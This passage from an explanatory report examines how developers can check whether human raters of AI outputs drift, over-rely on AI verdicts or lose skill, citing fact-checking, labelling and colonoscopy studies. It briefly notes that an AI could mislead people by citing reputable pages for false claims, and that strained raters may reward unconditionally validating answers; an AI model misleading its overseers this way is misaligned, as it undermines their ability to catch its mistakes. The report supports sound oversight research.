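| 9 | −0.8 | −1.6 | 3.9 |
| 10 | −0.7 | −1.4 | 4.8 |

The upper total stays at zero throughout. The lower total passes 4 in week 10 and raises the alarm. It was last at zero in week 4, which suggests that the change began in week 5. No single week was more than two standard deviations from normal, so checking each week separately against that limit would never have raised an alarm.

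SAS, another software company, describes the aim when choosing k and h as a long average wait for an alarm when nothing has changed and a short one after a real shift. The two goals conflict. If weekly averages are independent and follow a normal distribution, a standard approximation gives these figures for k = 0.5:

| Limit h | Weeks between false alarms, one rater | Weeks between false alarms, 50 raters | Weeks to detect a shift of one standard deviation |
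|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59 | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 168 | 3.4 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 465 | 9.3 | 10.4 |

With 50 raters, raising the limit from 3 to 5 reduces false alarms from almost one a week to about one every two months, but a real shift takes four weeks longer to detect on average. Smaller shifts take much longer to detect. With a limit of 4, detecting a shift of half a standard deviation takes about six months.

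After a rater retrains, the developer can start the totals partway to the limit instead of at zero, so that the chart signals sooner if the retraining didn't work. JMP cites calculations showing that this head start has little effect when nothing is wrong.

The developer should also chart the whole pool's average, since collective drift appears there. If 20 raters each vary by 0.5 points a week and their errors are independent, their average varies by only 0.11 points. A shared shift of 0.2 points would then trigger an alarm in about four weeks, but would be very hard to see in any one rater's scores.

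But raters who share working conditions may not err independently. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* applies the formula for a panel's effective votes to a large workforce. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and their judgments have a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. The 0.1 figure is an assumption, since nobody has measured this correlation for preference raters. A developer can avoid assuming a value by measuring how much the pool's average varies during a stable period.

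### Individual corrections in preference data

Differences between raters also affect training. A reward model learns from everyone's scores at once, and one person's 60 may mean the same as another's 80. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrected for this in PRISM by fitting a line for each of 1,394 people:

person's score = α × reward model's score + β

Here β measures how generous the person is, and α measures how widely they spread scores for the same difference in reward. A higher β means higher scores, so its sign is opposite to that of severity. A line fitted to a handful of ratings is unreliable, so the method pulls each person's α and β toward the average for everyone. The weight on the person's own estimate is τ² / (τ² + V), where τ² is how much people really vary and V is the uncertainty of that person's estimate. If τ² and V are equal, the result is halfway between the person's estimate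 and the average.

The corrections reduced the typical error in predicting held-out scores by 8.58%, from 25.5 points to 23.3. β alone reduced it by 7.46%. The method needed at least five ratings per person, and with about three, it did worse than using one line for everybody. It also made predictions worse for 28% of people.

The reward model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer stayed at 68.3% after the corrections, because a linear correction with a positive slope never changes which of two answers scores higher. Correcting for each rater's severity is therefore useful when the size of a score matters, as it does in some training methods, but not when the developer needs only a ranking.

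Raj also fitted the lines to the earliest 80% of each person's ratings and tested them on the rest. The error fell by 7.55%, which is not clearly different from the main result. So one fixed correction per person stayed useful throughout the PRISM study. But those people gave between 6 and 144 ratings each, so the result is weak evidence about someone who rates outputs every day for a year.

A fixed correction also averages over any drift. If a rater became stricter halfway through, the line would be too generous for the later scores and too harsh for the earlier ones. Fitting a new line every few months would reveal some of this drift, but only relative to the reward model. If developers retrained that model on scores from a pool of raters whose standards had shifted together, the model would learn the shift, and the individual corrections would no longer show it.

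*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* hypothesises that sustained exposure to distressing material shifts raters in the same direction, towards answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. If a share f of all labels comes from raters under such strain, and the strain raises their probability of preferring the validating answer by δ, the probability across the whole dataset rises by f × δ. For example, if a fifth of the labels are affected and δ is 15 percentage points, the dataset shifts by 3 points. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't reduce this shift, and testing the reward model on held-out labels from the same raters doesn't reveal it.

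The framework suggests looking for preferences that change within a working session, or for many raters changing at the same time. The hypothesis weakens if the changes disappear once the analyst accounts for topic, model version and rubric revisions. But the paper contains no data from raters, and its planned pilot would examine the language of three versions of a public model, not the people who trained it.

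Neither work shows whether a rater's standard changes over months of using AI. Raj's data include no comparison between periods with and without assistance, and the rater-state framework has not yet been used to measure any rater. To find out, a developer would have to collect anchor scores before raters start using an AI assistant and for months afterwards, ideally also from a similar group that starts using it later.

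### When anchor scores mislead

Memory can hide drift, because a rater who remembers giving an answer 8 may give it 8 again out of consistency, even though a similar new answer would now get 7. Raters are less likely to remember their earlier scores if the gaps are long, the items are unremarkable, and the supply of items is large. Someone who judges 200 items a week produces about 10,000 possible anchor items in a year, enough to rescore ten a week without repeating any item more than once. The developer can also include old outputs that the rater has never seen but that a reference panel scored at the time. If the rater's scores have shifted on the unfamiliar items but not on the familiar ones, memory is probably hiding drift.

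A new guideline should change the scores. If a developer tells raters to penalise long answers more heavily, lower scores for long anchor items show that the raters followed the instruction. The developer can measure the effect by having raters score the same anchor items just before the change and again soon after it. Short answers can serve as a comparison, because the instruction gives raters no reason to score them differently. The developer then restarts the control charts with the later scores as the new baseline.

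Guidelines can also leave the standard unclear. *A latent scale model to minimize subjectivity* describes two sets of criteria that US turfgrass evaluators have used. Under the first, evaluators compare each plot with grass grown in ideal conditions. Under the second, they take the actual conditions into account, so they may be more lenient after a harsh season without having drifted. Raters of AI outputs can likewise compare an answer with an ideal one or with what current models can do. If they use current models as the standard, they should become stricter about the same answer as models improve. Unless the guidelines specify which standard to use, the developer can't tell whether a rater who has become stricter has drifted or followed the instructions.

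Learning can look like drift too. *Rater severity differences in English language as a second language speaking assessment* reports an average severity of −0.20 units on the Rasch scale for teachers with no experience of rating high-stakes exams, −0.06 for those with one to three years, and 0.03 for those with four to six years, where higher values are stricter. The difference between the first and last groups is small, enough to lower a 50% chance of the higher of two scores to 44%. The groups were made up of different teachers, so the result doesn't prove that individuals grow stricter with experience. But if a similar change occurs in people who rate AI outputs, a pool of new hires would become slightly stricter because they were learning to rate better.

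The raters' written reasons can help separate learning from drift. If a rater lowers an anchor score because they first missed an invented citation, someone can check whether the citation exists. If it doesn't, the original score was the mistake. On tasks with correct answers, the developer can check whether the stricter rater is also right more often on gold items. On questions of taste, it can check whether the rater has moved toward or away from the reference panel, provided the panel's own standard has been stable.

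Anchor items also become outdated. A set of short chatbot answers from two years ago is little help in checking how raters now judge an agent that edits files for an hour. Their standard for the agent's work may have slipped even if their standard for short answers hasn't changed. *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* describes a related problem in exams, where a question's difficulty can change as teaching changes or as more people see it.

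Old outputs may make a rater's standard seem to have drifted when it hasn't. A rater may score an old answer lower than before because it comes straight after a much better one. To check for this, the developer can show some of the old anchor items in a batch of only outputs from the same period. If their scores return to their earlier level, the raters' standard has probably not changed.

The usual remedy for outdated items is to replace a few at a time, with raters judging the old and new items in the same period so that the developer can put both on one scale. If each replacement adds an independent error of 0.1 points, the comparison with the original standard is uncertain by about 0.35 points after twelve replacements. A developer that replaces items every month could therefore miss a slow change of a third of a point over a year. Keeping a small set of the original items in use throughout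 allows a direct comparison, at least for the kinds of output that models still produce.

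## Audits comparing assisted and unassisted judgments

Gold items can show that raters miss 40% of an AI's mistakes, but not whether the AI's help is the reason. Without that help, the same raters might have missed only 10% of the mistakes, or the same 40%. To find out, a developer has to compare judgments made with and without AI help on the same kind of item and in the same period.

### Withholding AI help on a random share of items

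In a random withholding audit, the rating software hides the AI's output on randomly chosen items. The AI still judges those items in the background, so the developer can later see how unassisted raters did on the ones the AI got wrong. Random selection gives the assisted and unassisted groups about the same mix of easy and hard items. If the software instead hid the output whenever the AI was unsure, the unassisted items would be harder and the comparison would be unfair.

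Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge decided whether arrested people should pay cash bail, and saw an algorithm's recommendation in a random subset of hearings. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of the 943 cases where the judge couldn't see it and in 75.5% of the 948 cases where the judge could. The rate of wrong decisions didn't change. The algorithm was a simple scoring formula that predicted how defendants would behave, so the result is weak evidence about how raters respond to a language model. But the trial shows that it is practical to withhold recommendations at random in high-stakes work where a person has to make every decision.

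The same researchers also addressed a problem many developers have. A developer may discover that code is faulty only if a rater approves it and someone runs it, so it never learns which rejected outputs were good. Suppose each group contains 1,000 outputs, with about the same number of good ones. Unassisted raters approve 700 good outputs and 60 bad ones, and assisted raters approve 740 good and 80 bad. The assisted raters therefore wrongly reject about 40 fewer outputs and wrongly approve 20 more, so they make about 20 fewer mistakes in total. The developer can then repeat the comparison using only outputs that the AI approved. If assisted raters approve more of the bad ones, they are letting more of the AI's mistakes pass.

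These comparisons assume that AI help on one item doesn't affect judgments of later items. Ben-Michael and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and limit their analysis to first arrests to make it more plausible. It is harder to defend for raters. A rater who repeatedly sees the AI flag invented citations may start checking citations on unassisted items too, which makes the AI's help look less useful than it is. A rater who has come to rely on the AI may put less effort into unassisted items, which makes the help look more useful than it is.

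A developer can reduce this carry-over by withholding AI help for whole days, or by assigning some raters to work with AI and others without it. But the second design compares different people, who may have different habits. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check AI suggestions for emissions figures in company reports. Attitudes toward AI predicted performance better than demographics did, and sceptical workers caught more errors. If one of two small groups happened to contain more sceptics, the resulting difference in performance could be mistaken for an effect of AI help.

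Raters can also see when the AI's advice is missing. They may guess that the item is part of an audit and take more care, or secretly consult an AI of their own. Withholding advice on some items might also change how raters treat it on later ones. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes an experiment to test this, in which one group gets advice on all eight tasks and another on only six. The advice is always correct, so the experiment can test whether withholding some advice makes people more willing to accept good advice, but it can't test the effect on accepting bad advice.

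Even a perfect audit measures only how well raters currently perform without AI. If months of assistance have weakened their skills, their unassisted results will already reflect the loss. Measuring that loss requires a withdrawal design, which compares people's performance before, during and after a period of assistance.

### Recording a verdict before and after the AI's

In a before-and-after audit, the rater gives a verdict, sees the AI's, and then gives a final verdict. Researchers call this the judge-advisor system. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made a yes-or-no prediction about a person and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then read an AI's prediction and explanation, showed they had read it by picking out the features the AI had highlighted, and made their final prediction.

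A before-and-after audit shows individual changes of mind, so it can identify the items on which the AI talked a rater out of a correct verdict. A random withholding audit only compares overall results, so it might find that raters catch 80% of the AI's mistakes alone and 60% with help, but not which verdicts the AI changed.

Asking raters for a first verdict before showing them the AI's changes the behaviour that the developer wants to measure. A rater who has already committed to an answer may defend it, so the audit can understate how much raters follow the AI in ordinary work, where they see its verdict immediately. A rater who knows that the AI's answer is coming may also give a careless first verdict, which makes the AI look more helpful than it is. Some raters would have changed their minds on a second look without any AI, so not every changed verdict is due to the AI.

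A developer can check for these problems by combining the two designs. If raters' first verdicts are right 70% of the time, but they are right 80% of the time on items where they know they won't get AI help, they are probably being careless with their first verdicts. Asking raters to reconsider some items without seeing the AI's verdict shows how often a second look alone changes the answer.

### Splitting the results by whether the AI was right

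Suppose a rater judges 1,000 items in a before-and-after audit. As in the earlier example, the AI is right on 90% of them and the rater alone on 80%.

| | AI wrong (100 items) | AI right (900 items) |
|---|---|---|
| First verdict right | 80 | 720 |
| Final verdict right | 50 | 840 |
| Right at first, then wrong | 30 | 0 |
| Wrong at first, then right | 0 | 120 |
| Wrong both times | 20 | 60 |

The rater's overall accuracy rises from 80% to 89% with the AI's help, but the error-catch rate, which uses only the AI-wrong column, falls from 80% to 50%. Sophie Bridgers of Google DeepMind describes this pattern in the talk *Scalable Oversight*, where she says assistance seems to help until someone looks separately at the cases where the AI was wrong.

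The rater over-relied on the AI on 30 items, giving up a correct verdict for the AI's wrong one. These were 38% of the 80 AI mistakes the rater had caught. The rater under-relied on the AI on 60 items, keeping a wrong verdict when the AI was right. These were a third of the 180 items on which the AI could have corrected the rater.

Some researchers define over-reliance more loosely. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) uses the term for accepting any incorrect suggestion, and Beck and colleagues use "undercorrection" for overlooking the AI's mistakes. Both definitions would cover the same 50 items in the table. But the rater would have missed 20 of those mistakes anyway, so hiding the AI's verdict could prevent only the other 30 errors.

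An audit that randomly withholds AI help from raters measures only the net effect of that help. For example, if raters catch 80% of errors without help and 50% with it, the net effect is a 30-point drop. The audit would find the same drop if, out of every 100 errors, the AI's evidence helped raters catch five more while its verdict led them to miss 35 others.

Overall accuracy can mislead even when people and AI together do better than either alone. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people who could question a chatbot outscored both the chatbot and people working alone. On factual questions, participants were right more often when they exchanged fewer messages with the chatbot, and most often when they exchanged none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and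 accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest.

Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of yes-or-no questions, and an AI is right on 75%, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person guesses on the rest, they get 70% right. If they accept the AI's answers on the rest instead, they get 85% right, which is better than either would do alone, but they still catch only 40% of the AI's mistakes. If the questions get harder and the person knows only 10% of the answers, accuracy only falls to 78%, while the share of AI mistakes caught falls to 10%.

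An audit should also count how often raters say they can't judge. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people without AI advice declined to answer 35% of the time, compared with 1% for people with it. Paying for accuracy raised the rate among people with advice only to 7%. If a developer scores "cannot judge" as a wrong answer, a rater who starts copying the AI instead of admitting ignorance will appear to have improved.

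### How many items an audit needs

Suppose the developer wants to tell an error-catch rate of 80% without help from one of 60% with it. It accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference in either direction when none exists, and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real one. The number of AI mistakes needed in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 82

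The 0.7 is the average of the two rates. If the AI errs on 10% of items, collecting 82 mistakes in each group requires about 820 random items per group, or 1,640 in all. The total of 164 mistakes is far more than the 29 needed to notice that one rater's rate has fallen from a known 80% to 60%, mainly because an audit has to estimate both rates.

| Error-catch rate without and with help | AI mistakes per group | Random items per group if the AI errs on 10% | Random items per group if the AI errs on 2% |
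|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 40% | 23 | 230 | 1,150 |
| 80% and 60% | 82 | 820 | 4,100 |
| 80% and 70% | 294 | 2,940 | 14,700 |

These figures assume independent judgments, but one rater's verdicts tend to resemble each other, so real audits need larger samples. Beck and colleagues estimated from earlier data that their sample had to be 1.25 times as large for a similar reason. The same factor would raise 82 mistakes to 103.

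Few raters judge enough items to be assessed individually. A rater who judges 200 items a week, with AI help on half of them, would need about eight weeks. It usually makes more sense to combine raters and test whether the AI's help harms their judgment overall.

The developer can withhold the AI's help less often, but then needs more items in total. If raters go without help on one item in ten, the audit needs about 470 unassisted items and 4,200 assisted ones. Raters would judge the assisted items anyway, but someone also has to establish the correct answers so that the developer can tell which of the AI's verdicts were wrong. Using a gold set where the AI is wrong on half the items reduces the requirement to 164 items per group, but the result then covers only the kinds of mistake in that set.

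A before-and-after audit needs fewer items because each item serves as its own comparison. If raters switch from a correct verdict to a wrong one on 20% of the AI's mistakes, and never switch the other way, about 37 mistakes are enough to detect the effect. Finding that many takes about 370 random items if the AI is wrong on 10% of them. The audit needs more items if raters switch in both directions.

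### The Google DeepMind fact-checking study

Jain and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of assisted and unassisted raters on AI outputs. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three people trained in fact-checking had judged each sentence, and Jain and colleagues treated the majority verdict as the correct answer.

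The AI fact-checker, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, broke each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed. The 280 hard sentences, on which people did better than the AI, were those with a confidence of 62% or less.

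The researchers then ran ten experiments on the less certain sentences, one without help and nine with different kinds of help. Each had about 72 workers, and nobody took part in more than one, so workers couldn't carry habits from assisted items to unassisted ones. The table shows three of the ten results for the 280 sentences. The 45% is an estimate from the other two figures in its row.

| What workers saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
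|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Workers who saw everything except the AI's confidence were slightly more accurate overall than those without help, but the difference was not statistically significant. They were about 15 points more accurate than unassisted workers when the AI was right and about 16 points less accurate when it was wrong. Adding the AI's confidence to the full output also led to over-reliance, as did showing the verdict and confidence without any reasoning. This happened even though the instructions warned workers several times that the AI could mislead them.

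A list of search results without selected quotations made no clear difference, and neither did a short debate in which workers saw one AI argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't. The researchers suspect that workers may have ignored both kinds of help. No kind of help saved time, and workers who saw only search results took longest.

Evidence without a verdict was the only kind of help that raised overall accuracy significantly (p = 0.023). But with nine comparisons, at least one result that strong would appear about one time in five even if no kind of help worked. The harm from showing the verdict together with evidence and reasoning is better established, because it was far too large to be chance and appeared again in a separate experiment that paid a bonus for accuracy. The bonus raised unassisted accuracy on sentences that the AI got wrong, from 61.4% to 67.1%,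 but didn't reduce over-reliance.

It is also unclear why evidence helps. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) discusses a study by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on a chatbot's wrong answers when it listed sources, yet clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. The researchers had chosen sources with correct information, but merely seeing a credible source may partly explain the effect. If so, an AI could also mislead people by citing reputable pages for false claims.

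Evidence also seemed to improve the combined method, in which people judge only the uncertain sentences and the AI's verdict is used for the rest. The method was 91.3% accurate when workers saw the AI's evidence and 89.3% accurate when they had no help. But the assisted votes came from a later round that was open to people who had already taken part, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

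By the third wave, workers from the same pool had done more fact-checking, for this team and others. This practice raised their unassisted accuracy to 82.7% on all sentences, and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the 280 hard ones. Evidence no longer made a significant difference. The full output with the AI's confidence lowered accuracy on the hard sentences to 70.0%.

The workers had improved with practice rather than lost skill, but the change shows that an audit's result can go out of date within a few rounds of work. A developer that tested the evidence on new workers and relied on that result would have kept showing it after it stopped helping. Results can also go out of date because the AI changes. Today's models make fewer and probably less obvious mistakes than a fact-checker built on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The finding that verdicts with reasoning cause over-reliance seems likely to apply to other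 rating work, since these workers were doing ordinary rating work, but the exact percentages will probably differ.

### Tasks without correct answers

When a task has no correct answer, the developer can't tell the AI's mistakes from its successes, but can still measure how far people's judgments move toward the AI's when it assists them.

Schroeder and colleagues compared assisted and unassisted judgments by asking 410 online workers to label excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston by theme. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts about Covid-19, marking themes such as distrust of vaccines. One group worked without AI suggestions. Three other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, which appeared as plain text for one group, as text that named AI as the source for another, and already highlighted on the form for the third.

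Without GPT-4's suggestions, a majority of the five workers chose 40% of the labels it had picked. With suggestions, that rose to between 81% and 87%. All five workers agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked alone and on 38% when the form highlighted them in advance. The suggestions didn't save time, although an extra question about their quality may have slowed workers down. Workers felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, but their results on simple comprehension checks stayed about the same.

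The change also affected the conclusions someone would draw from the labels. Unassisted workers found four excerpts in which people said they based vaccine decisions on data. Workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text found 19, which would make a rare motive look fairly common.

Evaluating GPT-4 against the assisted labels would also have overstated its performance. Schroeder and colleagues scored the model with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model adds wrong labels or misses right ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions. This matters to AI developers because a benchmark built from assisted judgments partly measures the model's agreement with its own suggestions.

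Some of the movement toward GPT-4's labels may have been an improvement, since its suggestions could have included themes that people had overlooked. The researchers repeated the experiment with suggestions from Llama, a model from Meta, and Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 against the labels of the people it had assisted. The two models' own labels matched each other less well, at 0.62. If both groups had only been noticing what was in the text, their labels should have moved toward the same answers. But each group's labels came to resemble those of the model it had seen, so at least some of the movement probably came from people following the suggestions.

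A developer can run a similar test by showing different raters suggestions from different models, or by occasionally changing a suggestion to another plausible one. If raters shift their judgments just as far toward the changed suggestion, they are following it regardless of its quality. The workers in this study were not specialists, and experts with firm views on a subject may shift less.

For numerical scores, a before-and-after audit can calculate the weight that a rater gives to the AI's advice:

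weight of advice = (final score − first score) / (AI's score − first score)

The weight a rater gives the AI's advice is 0 if they ignore it and 1 if they adopt its score. A rater who first gives an answer 4, sees that the AI gave it 8 and settles on 6 has a weight of 0.5. The formula doesn't work when the first score equals the AI's, so the developer has to leave those items out. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists assessing medical images gave an AI's advice an average weight of 0.51, and they leaned toward it more under time pressure. Expertise doesn't prevent anchoring, although reading a medical image is different from judging whether a chatbot's reply is helpful. An average weight doesn't show whether the pathologists' assessments got better or worse.

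### Requiring a first verdict before AI advice

Asking people for a verdict before they see the AI's can be a safeguard as well as a way to measure reliance. Designers call this a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts automatic acceptance and makes the person think. Medicine and aviation have long used other forcing functions, such as checklists and diagnostic "time-outs".

The evidence for forcing functions is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that they have reduced automation bias in single decisions more reliably than explanations have. It cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. But it also cites a study of 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from the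 AI's recommendations and did least for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. None of these studies involved people who rate AI outputs all day, and a safeguard that works on a few unfamiliar decisions may become routine after a thousand.

People may also hold their first judgment too weakly to keep it after seeing the AI's. In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers answered 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They first estimated how likely each of two answers was to be correct. They then read GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and updated their estimate. Finally, they researched the question online without AI for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate.

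When GPT-4 was wrong, participants became more confident in its answer after reading it, and on average even more confident after their research. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. One group also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. This group got 73% of final answers right, compared with 74% without the questions. GPT-4 alone got 75% right. Every participant gave a first estimate, so the experiment can't show whether doing so helped. It does show that a first estimate and 20 minutes of research aren't enough to protect people who know little about the subject from GPT-4's mistakes. Experts would probably be less likely to abandon their first verdict.

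The safeguard also has drawbacks. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites research in which people found the most effective forcing functions frustrating and cumbersome, and warns that too much disruption can overload people and make their work worse. Raters also have to do the whole job before seeing the AI's answer, so the AI saves them little time. Raters with a quota may enter an arbitrary first verdict just to see the AI's.

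The rating form should not make disagreement harder than agreement. When Beck and colleagues required workers to enter the correct figure each time they flagged an AI error, workers accepted more wrong suggestions. If raters have to justify a verdict only when it differs from the AI's, they have a similar incentive to let mistakes pass. Asking for a short reason with the first verdict, before the rater sees the AI's verdict, avoids this.

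Some annotation projects already keep people's first judgments independent of a model's. For *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) at the language-learning company Duolingo had annotators decide what short sentences revealed about the speaker, such as age or diet, before anyone considered a model's answer. A senior expert later reviewed some of the cases where the model and the annotator disagreed, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. The team chose this order partly because of Schroeder and colleagues' results, but didn't measure how much anchoring it prevented.

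A developer can test whether its own raters catch more AI mistakes when they must record a verdict before seeing the AI's than when they see the AI's immediately. Adding a third group that never sees the AI's verdict lets the developer measure how much of the lost accuracy this safeguard recovers. Under the same assumptions as before, each group needs to review about 82 AI mistakes.

The first verdicts are worth keeping even if the final ones are no better. In the example of 1,000 items, the rater's first verdict differs from the AI's on 260 items, including 80 real AI mistakes. After seeing the AI's verdict, the rater still disagrees on 110, including 50 real mistakes. If the developer sends only the final disagreements to its reference panel, the panel reviews 150 fewer items but doesn't see 30 mistakes that the rater had already found.

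## Skill loss and required practice without AI

An audit shows how well raters currently judge without AI. To learn whether they used to judge better, a developer needs results from before the raters began using AI, which it may never have collected. Colonoscopy clinics often have such results because they routinely record how often each doctor finds growths in the bowel. Most of the direct evidence on skill loss therefore comes from doctors.

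### Two colonoscopy studies with different answers

In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI detection systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. Clinics judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which they find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared the three months before four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 with the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. After its introduction, the AI was on for some days and off for others. The detection rate in procedures done without AI fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% after it.

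*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian study in which 13 doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. None of these changes was statistically significant.

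| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 13, of whom 6 were experienced |
| Procedures without AI | 1,443 | 3,274 |
| What counted as a success | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| When the later unassisted work took place | While doctors used AI on other days | After the clinics had removed the AI |
| Experienced doctors, before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | 28.3% and 27.2% |
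| Odds ratio, with 95% interval | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The odds are the chance of finding something divided by the chance of finding nothing, and an odds ratio below 1 means the odds fell. The Polish ratio is adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms, while the Norwegian ratio is adjusted only for differences between doctors.

The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a substantial loss. At the lower end of its interval, an odds ratio of 0.76, the experienced doctors' rate would have fallen from about 28% to 23%, nearly as far as in Poland. The two studies' intervals also overlap, and both include an odds ratio of 0.8, which would mean a fall from about 28% to 24%.

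The experienced doctors in the Norwegian study may also have been a poor test of skill loss, because AI didn't raise their detection rate and they may never have relied on it much. The study also counted only polyps of 5 mm or more, so it would have missed a decline in finding smaller ones. AI did help the seven less experienced doctors, whose detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with it and was 36.3% afterwards. But nearly all of the gain that remained afterwards disappears when the analysis accounts for differences between doctors. Three of the seven, all with below-average rates at the start, did 25 procedures or fewer in the final phase, which raised the group's average.

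A different weakness of the Polish study is that the AI wasn't the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take patients from their waiting lists. Procedures rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the recorded differences between patients, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remain. Doctors also find less when they hurry, and she points out that the study didn't report how long they spent inspecting the bowel.

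The results with AI also leave the cause of the decline unclear. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, below the 28.4% they had achieved without it a few months earlier, though the difference wasn't significant after adjustment. A change in patients or workload would lower detection rates both with and without AI, but so would a loss of skill that the AI only partly offset.

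The decline also varied between doctors and centres. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men, whose change could easily be due to chance. Rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good period to be followed by a more ordinary one. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure didn't change.

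Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months, so if the AI did cause the decline, it probably did so in some other way. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused when the AI was off. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was helping them, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

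A habit of this kind might disappear soon after the AI is removed, which Pedersen and colleagues suggest could explain why they found no loss. Their experienced doctors did an average of 174 procedures each after the AI was removed. If each doctor's rate had been six points lower for the first 30 procedures and then recovered, the average for the whole phase would have been only about one point lower. The actual difference was 1.1 points, though chance explains that equally well.

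A third study complicates this explanation. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura and colleagues report that unassisted detection did not decline in their own study, even though doctors alternated between procedures with and without AI, as doctors in Poland had. Doctors with high detection rates kept improving. But the study ran for three years, long enough that ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill.

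In a reply to several letters, the Polish team calls its own work hypothesis-generating. One of those letters, by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), has the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. The team's description seems right, because the evidence justifies measuring whether raters lose skill but doesn't show that they do. Like these doctors, raters search for uncommon faults while an AI points to some of them. But most of the raters' work is reading and reasoning, and few of them have decades of experience.

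The Polish figures also show how skill loss could distort an audit. In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures with AI and 22.4% without it, so the AI appeared to add about three percentage points. But the rate with AI was still about three points below the doctors' earlier unassisted rate. A developer that starts auditing a year after introducing an AI assistant can make only the first comparison, because it has no earlier unassisted rate to use.

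### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Randomized experiments give clearer evidence that AI help can leave people less able to work alone, but most involved people who were still learning. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) reviews several of them. In the best known, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without AI, but scored 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented the harm.

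Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar experiment with 52 programmers, a group closer to the people who check AI-written code. They asked the programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on how the library worked, what pieces of code did and why some of them failed. Anthropic, which supported the research, reports that the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The gap was widest on the debugging questions, which are closest to a code reviewer's job. The AI group didn't finish the tasks significantly faster.

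How the programmers used the assistant seemed to matter. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups by their pattern of use. In three groups, people kept thinking for themselves, for instance by asking only conceptual questions or having the AI write the code and then working out why it was correct. Those groups averaged between 65% and 86% on the quiz. The other three, which included people who handed over the whole task, averaged between 24% and 39%. The groups were small, and people chose their own approach, so the more able programmers may simply have asked better questions.

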